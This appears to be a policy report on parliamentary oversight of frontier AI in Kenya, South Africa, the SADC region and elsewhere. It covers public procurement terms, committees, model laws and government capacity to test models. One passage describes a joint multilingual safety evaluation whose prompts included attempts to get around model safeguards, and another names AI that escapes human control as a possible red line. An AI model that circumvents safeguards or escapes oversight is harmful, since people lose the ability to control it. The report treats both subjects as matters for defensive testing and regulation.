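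The contract can forbid the developer from training its models on patients' notes and limit how long it keeps them. Parliament can also require the ministry to remove names before sending anything. It could even require all processing to take place in Kenya, but a developer that doesn't run its model there would have to drop out. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports that critics of the AI Bill raised a similar objection on behalf of startups, arguing that most processing happens on servers abroad and that Kenya lacks the infrastructure to replace them. An open-weight model on a local server would meet the requirement, though its answers might be worse. If the notes do go abroad, the ministry will struggle to confirm that the developer has deleted them, because it must trust the company or an auditor the company lets in.

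The ministry can audit the system's performance without the developer's help. The ministry's software can record each question and answer, and Kenyan doctors can grade a sample, including some in Swahili and Dholuo. The AI Bill would classify healthcare systems as high-risk, so the ministry would have to assess the risks before deployment and the system would appear on a public register. These checks could show how often the model gives bad advice in Kenyan clinics, which is probably what patients most need to know.

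They would not show what data the model learned from or what the developer found in its own safety tests. If the model recommended a dangerous dose, the ministry could not tell whether the developer had known about the fault. The critics HapaKenya cited argued that Kenyan firms using global models might find it technically impossible to supply the audit trails the Bill demands. A ministry would have the same difficulty. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South African MPs have doubted whether anyone can audit complex AI systems.

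If a patient is harmed, parliament can make the ministry pay compensation no matter who caused the error, so that the family doesn't have to sue in California. Jessy Maruti, who runs Kenya's ICT Authority, told the September webinar, "Government accountability cannot be delegated to a vendor or an algorithm." The ministry could then try to recover the money from the developer, but only if its contract allowed this. It might also need the developer's internal records to prove fault. Parliament could require contracts to hold the supplier responsible unless it hands over those records.

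South Africa's draft policy proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by algorithms when legal liability is uncertain, according to the IPU's webinar record. The fund could compensate victims sooner, but taxpayers would cover the cost of developers' mistakes unless suppliers paid into it.

The health ministry's best chance of getting the missing information is to ask for it in the tender. Developers already prepare documents for the EU, so supplying copies would take little extra work. They are less likely to share unpublished results, such as those on how users can defeat the model's safeguards. The ministry doesn't need all of these results, but it does need to know what medical errors the model makes, which languages it handles poorly and when it changes. Parliament could forbid the ministry to buy a model without that information.

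### Kenya's two committees

Each chamber of Kenya's Parliament has a committee responsible for AI, and the two have approached the subject differently. The Senate's committee had a bill to consider, which Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored while the ICT ministry was still consulting on a national AI policy. In May, Orembo (2026) warned in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* that the bill risked getting ahead of the policy that should have guided it. Earlier, in 2023, the Robotics Society of Kenya had petitioned for a law requiring robotics and AI businesses to register with the government, but technology experts opposed it and it never advanced.

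In its report of 7 October 2026, the Senate committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with Nyamu's Bill. According to Whitehead, the committee wanted a national policy first. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that it also feared heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. The Senate still listed the Bill for its second reading on 26 November but had published no outcome by 1 December.

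The National Assembly's Committee on Communication, Information and Innovation has a broader agenda for 2026. Its chair, John Kiarie, wants Parliament to examine how the government develops, buys and uses AI, particularly where automated systems affect people's livelihoods and access to essential services. That includes checking whether AI purchases are worth the money. In October the committee was given a month to report on AI in education and healthcare, according to UA.News' *Kenyan committee given a month to report on AI in education*. The report does not appear to have been published so far. It could be the committee's most useful work this year, especially if it lists the systems that schools and hospitals already use.

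At the November hearing, the ministry promised to send its AI policy to Cabinet by December and to start work on a government bill in January 2027, according to Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation*. The bill would cover discrimination in automated decisions, human oversight and personal information, among other subjects. Kenya holds a general election in 2027, so the current Parliament may run out of time to pass it. MPs seemed at least as worried about the election campaign, and one, Mohamed Tubi, said people were already using fabricated images against politicians.

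### South Africa's missing draft

Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy, which contained invented citations, on 26 April 2026, 16 days into a two-month comment period. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, he said his office had examined the policy's substance but had taken its references on trust.

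The IPU's record links the withdrawal to public comments, so Parliament's oversight came afterwards. The communications committee said it took the matter seriously and called a hearing for 26 May, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2026). Officials told MPs that a panel of seven experts would review the draft and that a new version should reach Cabinet by November. The department had suspended two officials during an investigation, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).

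The committee had less success when it asked about the new draft. At a meeting on 17 November, officials said they had no mandate to brief MPs on it. The drafting team was due to submit the draft to Malatsi on 30 November, and Cabinet should consider it by March 2027. Cabinet would mainly be approving it for public comment, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Another round of revisions and a second Cabinet decision would follow, with no date set.

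TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) also reports that MPs are considering a dedicated AI Act, which one of the committee's researchers proposed. The withdrawn policy would have created several new regulators, but Sangoni-Diko had argued in July that South Africa has enough and should coordinate them better. She also said that current laws cover the data that goes into AI systems and the labelling of their outputs, but largely don't cover how a system turns that data into outputs. An Act could require developers to explain this, but they may not fully understand it. MPs could more easily require evidence that a system performs well enough for its intended use.

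### Zimbabwe, Ireland and Canada

Zimbabwe's Parliament has turned to universities for help with AI. Its Speaker, Jacob Mudenda, said in October 2025 that it was working with the University of Zimbabwe on a law to regulate AI, according to iAfrica. He gave no date for a bill. Parliament also had an agreement with Bindura University of Science Education on the technical side of using AI. Academics can help MPs write a workable law and understand published research, but they are no more likely than the MPs to see a developer's private test results.

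Ireland's Parliament has a committee that examines AI across all government departments, whereas most committees follow one ministry. Its first interim report, published on 16 December 2025, made 85 recommendations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. The recommendations included strengthening the regulators that will enforce the EU's AI Act. Ireland has chosen to divide enforcement among 15 existing regulators, with a new AI Office to coordinate them. The committee is temporary, but its early experience suggests a permanent one may work better.

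Kenya or Zimbabwe could set up a similar committee cheaply, but Ireland's other advantages would be harder to copy. Some of the world's leading AI companies have large operations in Ireland, so Irish MPs can question their staff in Dublin. Those companies also can't ignore the EU's AI Act without putting their European business at risk.

Like Kenya, Canada relies on foreign companies for frontier models. A Senate committee has been studying AI's effects since October 2025, including who controls Canadian data. It published an interim report, the Senate of Canada's *Eleventh Report* (2026), in June, and its final report is due by the end of December.

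### Staff, diplomacy and market size

Few parliaments have staff who can judge a developer's technical claims. In August 2025, Kiarie called for a parliamentary office on science and technology to guide Kenya on AI, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *National Assembly Urged to Establish Science and Technology Office*. South Africa's Parliament is giving its members basic training, which could help an MP notice when a supplier has avoided a question. Testing the supplier's answer takes specialists and equipment, so most parliaments would need a regulator or a safety institute to do it for them.

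Ministers and diplomats decide what to ask for at AI talks in Geneva or New Delhi, and MPs may learn of a new commitment only after the government has made it. UNDP warns that parliaments without AI expertise could also lose power to the executive at home as ministries automate more decisions. MPs could require the government to publish its aims before each summit and report back afterwards. This would need no specialists, and would give the opposition and campaigners a chance to object before any agreement is final.

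A small market is harder to overcome. If meeting Kenya's demands cost a developer more than it earned there, it could stop serving the country. Kenyan startups that build on the developer's model could not leave so easily, and they would be the first to face inspections and fines. A strict law aimed at foreign AI can therefore harm local businesses most, a concern similar to the Senate committee's.

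Conditions on government contracts carry less of this risk, because they apply only to companies that want public money. They would not affect a startup that sells only to farmers or shops. But a frontier developer might not bid for a contract with one health ministry, because the ministry would be a small customer. If several parliaments adopted the same conditions, perhaps based on a regional model law, the developer could prepare one set of documents and sell to all their governments.

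## Networks of parliaments and what they can change

In June 2025, southern Africa seemed close to having a regional model law on AI. Nyeve, in *Sadc PF finalises Model Law on AI*, quoted Justin Tokley, president of the SADC Parliamentary Forum, as saying that the Forum was set to finalise a text as a benchmark for national laws. ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation* gave a more cautious account, reporting that delegates had encouraged the Forum to finish its draft. The Forum does not appear to have adopted the law since, and its members' meeting in November 2026 was mainly about child marriage.

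The Forum brings together 15 national parliaments from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 16 states. It is a parliamentary network, a standing body through which legislators from several countries share knowledge, agree on positions or draft common laws. A parliament in Malawi or Lesotho has little influence over AI on its own, but a network could give it more through shared expertise, model laws, joint negotiating positions and coordinated market conditions.

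### What a network could add

Few parliaments can afford an analyst who can spot what a developer's safety report leaves out, but fifteen parliaments could share three. If a supplier told a Malawian parliamentary committee that independent experts had tested its medical model, a shared analyst could find out which tests they ran, whether any used Chichewa, and what the supplier had told Namibian MPs a year earlier. The analyst would still not have access to the developer's unpublished results. Sharing analysts would require permanent staff, a regular contact in each parliament, and government contracts that let committees compare suppliers' answers.

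A model law is a text that a network writes for national parliaments to copy or adapt. The Forum's model law on child marriage was meant to let national drafters copy provisions into their own bills with few changes, according to AfricanLII's *SADC model law on child marriage* (2017). But most SADC states are dualist, which means that a regional rule has no legal force in the country until parliament passes an Act. Boemo Sekgoma, the Forum's secretary general, made this point in a speech that Magadza (2023) reported.

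A model law on AI would save small parliaments much of the drafting, and developers would face similar duties across the region. Each country would still need a minister or MP to sponsor the bill, time to debate it, and a regulator able to enforce it. If the drafters wrote the model law for South Africa's regulators, Lesotho might pass it and then be unable to apply it. Support from governments would help, and Zimbabwe's government told the Forum in 2025 that national AI laws should align with regional standards such as SADC's model laws (Kooper, 2025, *57th Plenary Report of SADC PF*).

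Legislators can also agree on a demand before their governments enter negotiations. Ministers and diplomats do the negotiating, so legislators would have to settle the wording months ahead and then use hearings or budget debates to press their own governments to adopt it. They would need to start now to influence the UN's second dialogue on AI in May 2027.

SADC parliaments have agreed on a joint position before. According to the Parliament of South Africa, the SADC Parliamentary Forum resolved to back a single candidate, Tulia Ackson of Tanzania, for the 2023 to 2026 presidency of the Inter-Parliamentary Union. She won, but parliaments vote in that election themselves, whereas at the UN they would depend on their governments.

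Parliaments could put the most pressure on a developer by jointly setting conditions for selling in their countries. For example, fifteen parliaments might forbid their health ministries to buy a medical model unless its developer disclosed how often it made dangerous errors in each language. To be effective, the rules would need the same wording and similar starting dates, and the ministries would need to spend enough between them to make compliance worthwhile for the developer. The Southern African Development Community (SADC) has roughly 400 million people, but its member states' health ministries have little money for AI.

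A developer could also offer Zambia a discount to drop the condition. Zambia would save money while the other fourteen lost bargaining power. Governments can prevent this more easily than parliaments because they sign the contracts and can make binding agreements with each other. SADC is developing a regional AI model policy and regulatory framework, according to allAfrica's *Harnessing AI to Strengthen SADC Parliamentary Effectiveness*. The Forum might therefore contribute most by getting a few purchasing conditions into that text.

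### Members, powers and money

The existing networks differ in who can join and how close they are to anyone with binding power.

| Network | Members | Mandate | Main funding | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) | 183 national parliaments in late 2025 | Dialogue and support for parliaments | Members' contributions, with donors for some projects | Resolutions, guidelines, a record of parliaments' work on AI |
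| Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) | About 180 national, state, provincial and territorial legislatures | Democratic governance and exchange of practice | Members' subscriptions | Training, conferences, benchmarks |
| Parliamentarians for Global Action | More than a thousand individual legislators | Human rights, peace and the rule of law | Grants from governments and foundations | Campaigns for treaties and national laws |
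| OECD Parliamentary Group on AI | Legislators and parliamentary officials who work on AI | Exchange on AI policy | The OECD | Meetings and access to OECD analysis |
| Pan-African Parliament | Five legislators from each participating African Union state | Advice to the African Union | African Union budget, with donors | Recommendations |
| SADC Parliamentary Forum | 15 national parliaments | Recommendations to SADC and its members | Members' contributions, with donors for projects | Model laws and resolutions |
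| ECOWAS Parliament | Legislators from 12 West African states | Mostly advice on regional legislation | A levy on imports into the region | Opinions and resolutions |
| African and West African networks on internet governance | Individual legislators | Exchange on internet policy | No known budget of their own | Joint statements |

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) has the widest membership of national parliaments, and its assembly unanimously passed a resolution on AI in October 2024. But the US Congress does not belong to the IPU, so the vote did not include the legislature with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association has no American or Chinese members. It does include state and provincial legislatures, which can be useful in federations such as India and Nigeria, where states run many public services.

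The OECD describes its group as the first international network of legislators dedicated to AI policy. The group connects the OECD's AI research with MPs and officials who have expertise or responsibilities in the field, so it suits the chair of an AI committee better than an MP whose parliament has no such committee. The OECD created the group in 2020 and had to re-establish it in 2026, so these networks can lapse even when a well-resourced organisation runs them.

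Legislators join Parliamentarians for Global Action as individuals, so an opposition MP can take part without the Speaker's approval. This matters where the government controls parliament. The network is best known for urging states to join the International Criminal Court. That work meant persuading one parliament after another to ratify a treaty, and a treaty on AI would need the same kind of persuasion.

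The Pan-African Parliament and the ECOWAS Parliament mostly advise, but the member governments of the organisations they belong to can make binding agreements, as West African governments did in 2010 with a common act on data protection. In 2014 the African Union adopted a protocol that would give the Pan-African Parliament a formal role in proposing model laws. The protocol needs 28 ratifications and had only about half of them ten years later.

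The internet governance networks are looser groups that meet mainly around regional sessions of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed discussion forum that makes no rules. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Parliamentary Track* (2024), the West African forum produced a full report and a communiqué in a year when it held sessions for parliamentarians. That November, Chile's Chamber of Deputies helped organise a comparable meeting, a parliamentary summit on AI, ahead of the Latin American regional forum. MPs can gain contacts and arguments at such events, but a communiqué has no effect until someone uses it in their own country.

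### From Kuala Lumpur to Arusha

About 200 MPs, parliamentary staff and experts from 65 countries met in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025 to discuss parliaments' role in governing AI. The IPU, the CPA, the UN Development Programme and Malaysia's parliament organised the conference. The IPU's *Provisional list of participants* (2025) includes three legislators from Algeria but only parliamentary officials from Angola: the National Assembly's secretary general, its ICT director and its head of careers and salaries.

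The IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) asks for "an equal voice for the Global South" and rejects the concentration of power in a few hands. It also calls on governments and companies to agree rapidly on safety measures and on red lines that AI must not cross, but it doesn't say what the red lines should be. They might cover AI that helps people build biological weapons, AI that escapes human control, or something much more ordinary. Without a list, an MP in Nairobi can't usefully ask a minister whether Kenya supports the red lines.

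The declaration's 13 recommendations are mainly about what parliaments should do at home. They include training members, finding independent experts, creating oversight bodies, reviewing data protection and cybersecurity laws, and agreeing rules for AI in election campaigns. One encourages parliaments to take part in international talks. Another proposes a shared AI platform for parliaments, which could help with legislative drafting and scrutiny. None covers testing models before release, access to developers' results or limits on training, and the word "frontier" does not appear in the declaration.

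The participants asked parliaments to report their progress by 1 June 2026 and the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. In April, an IPU committee meeting in Istanbul took up the declaration and asked member parliaments to choose MPs and staff for regular exchanges on AI. It also wanted them to bring parliamentary views into the making of international norms, according to IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee counted more than 60 parliaments that had taken significant action on AI, compared with the 57 the IPU had recorded in November.

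The IPU, the CPA and the UN Development Programme then held parliamentary sessions at three events in Geneva in July 2026. The first was a side event at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, separate from the governments' main discussions. Panellists discussed parliamentary oversight, with examples from Jordan, Romania and the United Kingdom, according to the IPU (2026). Romania, for instance, has proposed a parliamentary committee on AI.

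The next day's session, at the AI for Good summit, was about how MPs shape, fund and oversee national AI strategies. Speakers gave examples such as Jordan's use of AI to deal with water scarcity. They also warned that many parliaments, especially in the Global South, need better technical advice and research support, and asked the international system to help. At the last session, held at the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, MPs discussed comprehensive AI laws and children's rights.

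The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's account of these meetings, *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026), includes a complaint that AI develops much faster than parliaments make laws or review policy. It adds that many parliaments in developing countries can't get the expertise to assess the risks. Seven months after the Kuala Lumpur conference, legislators were still asking for the kind of expert help that the declaration had urged parliaments to find.

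In October 2026 the IPU's assembly met in Arusha, Tanzania, and its committee on peace and security held a panel on military AI. Mohamed Al-Orabi, speaking for the Arab Parliament, an assembly of legislators from Arab states, called for a binding international convention. It would keep humans responsible for the use of force, ban systems that can decide to kill without human control, and require states to conduct legal reviews, according to Sada El-Balad's *مستشهدا بغزة.. البرلمان العربي يحذر من مخاطر استخدامات الذكاء الاصطناعي عسكريا* (2026). He cited Israel's use of AI in Gaza as proof that the Arab region had already experienced the dangers.

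Marwan Al Muhairi, a delegate from the United Arab Emirates, called for parliamentary oversight and common international standards for military AI, according to WAM's *FNC participates in IPU meetings on peace, security, science, technology* (2026). His speech did not commit any government to act. BGIPU's *153rd IPU Assembly to convene in October in Arusha, Republic of Tanzania* (2026) had announced that the resolution expected from the assembly would be about people with disabilities.

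Very little of this work was about frontier models. Armed forces might use such models to analyse intelligence or plan operations, but much simpler systems can also select a target. The speakers in Arusha were mostly concerned with who is responsible for killing. The IPU's web page on its AI work, *Artificial intelligence*, does mention potential extinction-level events and calls for a response that particularly involves the Global South. But in the Kuala Lumpur declaration, only the sentence on safety measures and red lines comes close to limiting what developers may build.

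MPs reasonably concentrate on elections, public services and their own lack of expertise, since they have more control over these than over an AI laboratory in San Francisco. As a result, their networks have no joint position on frontier AI to give their governments. One agreed demand, such as publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests in a standard form, would be more useful in New York than a general call for red lines.

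### Campaigns on superintelligence

Some legislators have organised around frontier risks, mainly in rich countries. ControlAI, an advocacy organisation, asks them to support statements about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It had no parliamentary contacts in Britain in December 2024, but sixteen months later 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an evaluation that also recommends further funding for ControlAI. The number of signatures is impressive for a team of about three full-time policy advisers.

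In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). American legislators have also proposed a ban, according to Perrigo (2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

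ControlAI also campaigns in Canada and Germany. The Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement*, which several MPs and senators support, asks Canada to negotiate an international ban with a means of verification. The German version also asks Canada to negotiate the ban, evidently because someone copied the text without changing the country. Legislators who copy model laws could make the same mistake.

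ControlAI appears to have no African campaign, and its British, Canadian and German statements show no African legislators among their supporters. African MPs have no frontier developer to regulate, but they could add influence over a large bloc of UN votes, which the existing signatories lack. African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by a vote. If MPs persuaded their governments to act together, they could help get a treaty on the agenda.

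Negotiating a treaty is easier than getting the most important states to join it. A majority of UN members negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would have the same weakness. African MPs might reasonably decide to spend their time on hospital contracts rather than a ban, or ask for an AI testing programme in return for supporting one.

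### The child marriage law after ten years

The SADC Parliamentary Forum's model law on child marriage is the best available test of whether a regional model law works. Drafting began in 2015, according to UNFPA, the UN's population agency, and the Forum adopted the text on 3 June 2016. The law sets the minimum age of marriage at 18 for both sexes, without exceptions. Every SADC government can follow that rule without new technology, so the law is simpler to implement than one on AI would be.

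Two years later, Gender Links (2018) found that countries had made little progress in turning the model into national law. Mozambique passed its law in 2019, three years after the Forum's vote, and included most of the model's provisions. Zimbabwe banned marriage under 18 in a new Marriage Act in 2022, and Zambia did so without exceptions in 2023, according to the SADC Parliamentary Forum's *Report of the Regional Parliamentary Model Laws Oversight Committee* (2024).

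By late 2025, seven of SADC's 16 states set the minimum marriage age at 18 without exceptions, five set it at 18 with exceptions, and four allowed marriage at a lower age. Divya Srinivasan of the women's rights organisation Equality Now gave this count in allAfrica's *Lawmakers Urged to Consider Emerging Drivers of Child Marriage* (2025). So after nine years, fewer than half the states met the model law's central requirement.

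Fewer probably did so because of the model law. The Forum's 2024 review covered five countries and described only Mozambique's law as inspired by the model. Zimbabwe's constitution had already prohibited child marriage in 2013, and in 2016 a court relied on it to strike down part of the old Marriage Act. The review also noted that in some cases there was too little information to show how legal changes had come about.

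Other countries have moved slowly. South Africa's marriage bill, pending in 2024, was still before Parliament in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Speaker Leads Multiparty Parliamentary Delegation to the 59th Plenary Assembly* (2026). A country can evidently take up one model law and leave another alone for years. In 2024 the Forum found no sign of reform on child marriage in Angola. By June 2026 Angola was hosting a review of its progress on several model laws, and its parliament had changed election laws in line with another model law, according to allAfrica's *Luanda Hosts SADC 'S Meeting On Legislative Harmonization*.

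Equality Now's *A decade of progress* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that most SADC countries have made significant progress in aligning their laws with the model and that the text inspired campaigns as well as legislation. Equality Now has an interest in that conclusion because it has worked with the Forum to promote the law. Its view is still compatible with Srinivasan's count, since a country that raises the age to 18 with exceptions has made progress but falls short of the model.

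Changing the law is also only part of the work. Bevis Kapaso of Plan International, a children's charity, told legislators that child marriage had fallen from 40% of marriages to 35% since 2016, with most of the decline in towns and cities. Those figures don't show how much of the fall the new laws caused.

If the Forum adopted a model law on AI in 2027 and countries took it up at the same pace, the first would follow in 2030 and seven would meet its main requirement by 2036. Any list of dangerous capabilities or threshold for training compute could be obsolete before the first parliament voted on it. The drafters would do better to include duties that will stay relevant for longer, such as naming an official responsible for each system and giving ministries notice when a supplier changes its model. National regulators could then update the technical details without a new Act.

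AI legislation might spread faster than the child marriage law, because few families or religious leaders have strong views on how a ministry buys software. But it would face opponents that the child marriage law didn't, including foreign suppliers and perhaps officials who already use AI to watch the public.

Delay causes practical problems, as the Forum's model law on public finance suggests. A study for the African Forum and Network on Debt and Development compared the model law with the national laws of Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe. All three countries had passed their finance laws after taking on huge debts, and all three had weak penalties for breaking them. With AI, a ministry might similarly sign a long contract and move its records onto a supplier's system before there is a law on what it should demand.

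### Binding force, turnover and donors

The Forum's own members complain that it can't make anyone adopt its laws. At the November 2026 assembly, Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that without a binding parliament, model laws "depend on whether each country feels like domesticating them" (allAfrica, *Mudenda Leads Final Push to Turn SADC Forum Into a Real Parliament*). The Forum was meeting in Eswatini when it adopted the child marriage law in 2016, but a year before Dlamini's speech the country was still among the four with a lower minimum age.

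Even without a binding declaration, legislators can pass a binding law at home, as Mozambique shows. But when they don't, nobody may notice. In 2024 the Forum's committee on model laws said that member parliaments had responded poorly to its requests for updates. It recommended a permanent contact in each parliament, and the November assembly planned to launch an online dashboard that tracks progress on child marriage. A similar dashboard for AI could show which parliaments have required impact assessments or put conditions on public contracts, and give opposition MPs and journalists a reason to ask why their own parliament hasn't.

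The Forum also wants to become a regional parliament with the power to legislate. Ministers of justice, the Council of Ministers and the SADC summit must first approve a protocol, and then 11 of the 16 states must ratify it, according to allAfrica's *Mudenda Pushes for Finalisation of SADC Parliament Ahead of 2027 Target*. The Forum had earlier aimed for August 2026, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *SADC parliaments forge united front*, and the new target of 2027 looks optimistic. Coordinated rules on AI purchases shouldn't wait for the new parliament, because ministries could use the same contract terms without any change to the Forum's powers.

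Networks also lose members at every election. Members of the committee on model laws serve for two years, and its September 2024 meeting was largely an introduction for newcomers. An MP who has learned how developers test their models may lose their seat just before a useful bill comes up. In Kenya, the legislators with the most experience of AI policy all face an election in 2027.

Nelson Kalangula, a Namibian MP, offered a partial answer at the November assembly when he said that leaders change but the people who implement laws stay. allAfrica's *Namibia Urges Stronger Enforcement of Child Marriage Laws* reports that he stressed keeping institutional knowledge through political change. On this view, Angola's decision to send officials to Kuala Lumpur makes some sense, since the officials may still be in their jobs after the next election. But officials can't introduce a bill or question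 a minister in a committee. A network needs long-serving staff who can brief new MPs, and enough MPs from different parties that one election doesn't remove them all.

The complaint that donors set the agenda is harder to answer. By 2024 the Forum had approved work on model laws about prison oversight, mining, strategic assets and constitutional government, but lack of money slowed progress. Its work on child marriage had support from UNFPA and Equality Now, which helped provide research, policy briefs and advocacy. This suggests that work on subjects without an outside sponsor moves more slowly, though it doesn't prove that donors chose the priority, because child marriage is a serious problem in the region whoever pays for the work.

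Even after years of donor support, however, nine of the 16 states still fell short of the child marriage law's main requirement. The Forum's leaders also choose some subjects themselves. Its executive committee approved AI as the theme for the 2025 assembly, according to the SADC Parliamentary Forum's *EXCO Report on Policy matters to the 57 Plenary Assembly* (2025). That theme was about using AI in parliaments' own work, though, not about regulating developers.

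Donor influence could be a bigger problem for AI than for child marriage because many potential funders have a direct interest in the rules. A developer might pay for training that recommends light regulation, a rich government might promote its own standards, and an advocacy group might fund work on superintelligence when MPs have more questions about hospital software. Networks can reduce the risk by publishing who pays for each project and letting members choose the subjects before anyone looks for money. They could also pay for the most important staff themselves. If each of the Forum's 15 parliaments contributed $20,000 a year, the resulting $300,000 could employ a few analysts who answered to legislators rather than donors.

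## Regulators and safety institutes: gaining the ability to test

An analyst who works for several parliaments can ask a developer which tests it ran, but someone has to test the model in Chichewa or Kiswahili to find out whether the results hold in those languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Speakers of some local languages describe a woman's waters breaking with words that translate literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that took the words literally could miss an emergency, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

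A health regulator that can't test models might learn of such a fault only when clinics complain. Until then it would have the developer's report and perhaps a summary from an American or British institute. Many small countries accept foreign safety tests for cars, which usually works because brakes behave the same way in Malawi as in Germany. A language model can behave differently in each language, so a foreign test may be a poor guide to how it answers a Malawian nurse. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about AI's risks, Orembo reports.

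### What an evaluation takes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that public institutes from eight countries and the EU ran together in early 2025. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so they needed no special permission. They assembled about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. They translated all or some of these into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the results.

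Singapore's institute ran the prompts in all ten languages. A third model gave each answer a first label, and staff at the participating institutes then judged the answers. The work needed local knowledge throughout. For example, the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was useless as a copyright test because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired.

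The steps need different resources:

| Step | Staff | Compute | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the model | Someone to negotiate with the developer and protect what it shares | None for an API; enough memory to load an open-weight model | None special for a released model; the developer's consent, or a law that compels it, for an unreleased one |
| Designing the test | Native speakers and specialists, such as nurses or fraud investigators | Very little | Permission to use any personal data, such as patients' notes |
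| Running it | Software engineers | Anything from one computer to a cluster, or fees for an API | Terms of use that allow testing, or legal protection for testers |
| Judging the answers | Native speakers, specialists and a statistician | Little, unless another model does the first sorting | Freedom to publish, and a regulator with power to act on the results |

Simple tests need little compute. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open-weight model with 100 requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, which took about two hours on one consumer computer. Testing large open-weight models, or AI agents that carry out long tasks, takes far more compute.

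*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and identifies other obstacles. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and a team led from Barcelona analysed them on a single consumer-grade chip. The hospitals could have afforded the chip, but they lacked the specialists and the authority to design the study. In another, the African research community Masakhane designed its own benchmark but relied partly on free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models. A company can stop giving credits, which might make researchers more cautious about what they publish.

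Adan and colleagues rated the African participants' independence as high in only two of the twelve projects. One was a speech-recognition project by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 chip-hours for one of its studies. The other was SAfriSenti, a South African university project that used its own hardware and some rented servers. The rating is a little generous to Sunbird, because Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money, and a grant still ends even though the donor can't withdraw it at will. None of the benchmarking projects documented access to an unreleased model, so their evidence arrived after the developer had decided to release the model.

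Kenya's legal basis for testing AI systems is also weak. The AI Bill, which would grant powers to inspect them, has not passed, and the national AI policy is still a draft. The Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. This should help it learn about local products, but Orembo finds that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

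### The testing network and Kenya's place in it

The main forum for government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists government bodies from ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

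The network runs joint tests and publishes guidance. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to best practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable and record results, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A regulator in Accra can use the guide without belonging to the network, but the guide does not provide access to unreleased models.

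Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in New Delhi that Kenya was the network's only member from the Global South. That is true by income, because the other nine members are all rich. On a purely diplomatic definition, Singapore also counts, since it belongs to the Group of 77 at the UN. Kenya is the only African member, and India, Brazil and China are not members, so Thigo's broader complaint about exclusion stands under either definition.

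Kenya's part in the joint tests has grown. The first, in November 2024, produced results for Swahili and Yoruba, but with no documented African role in the analysis. In the multilingual test of early 2025, Kenyan staff judged the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. For the network's July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Among the members not leading that exercise, only Kenya and one other contributed new tasks.

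However, Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of these exercises. Those leading the exercises ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. There is no record of Canada running a model either, so money can't be the whole explanation, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated compute. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would be cheap, because the network could rent computing power for Kenyan staff.

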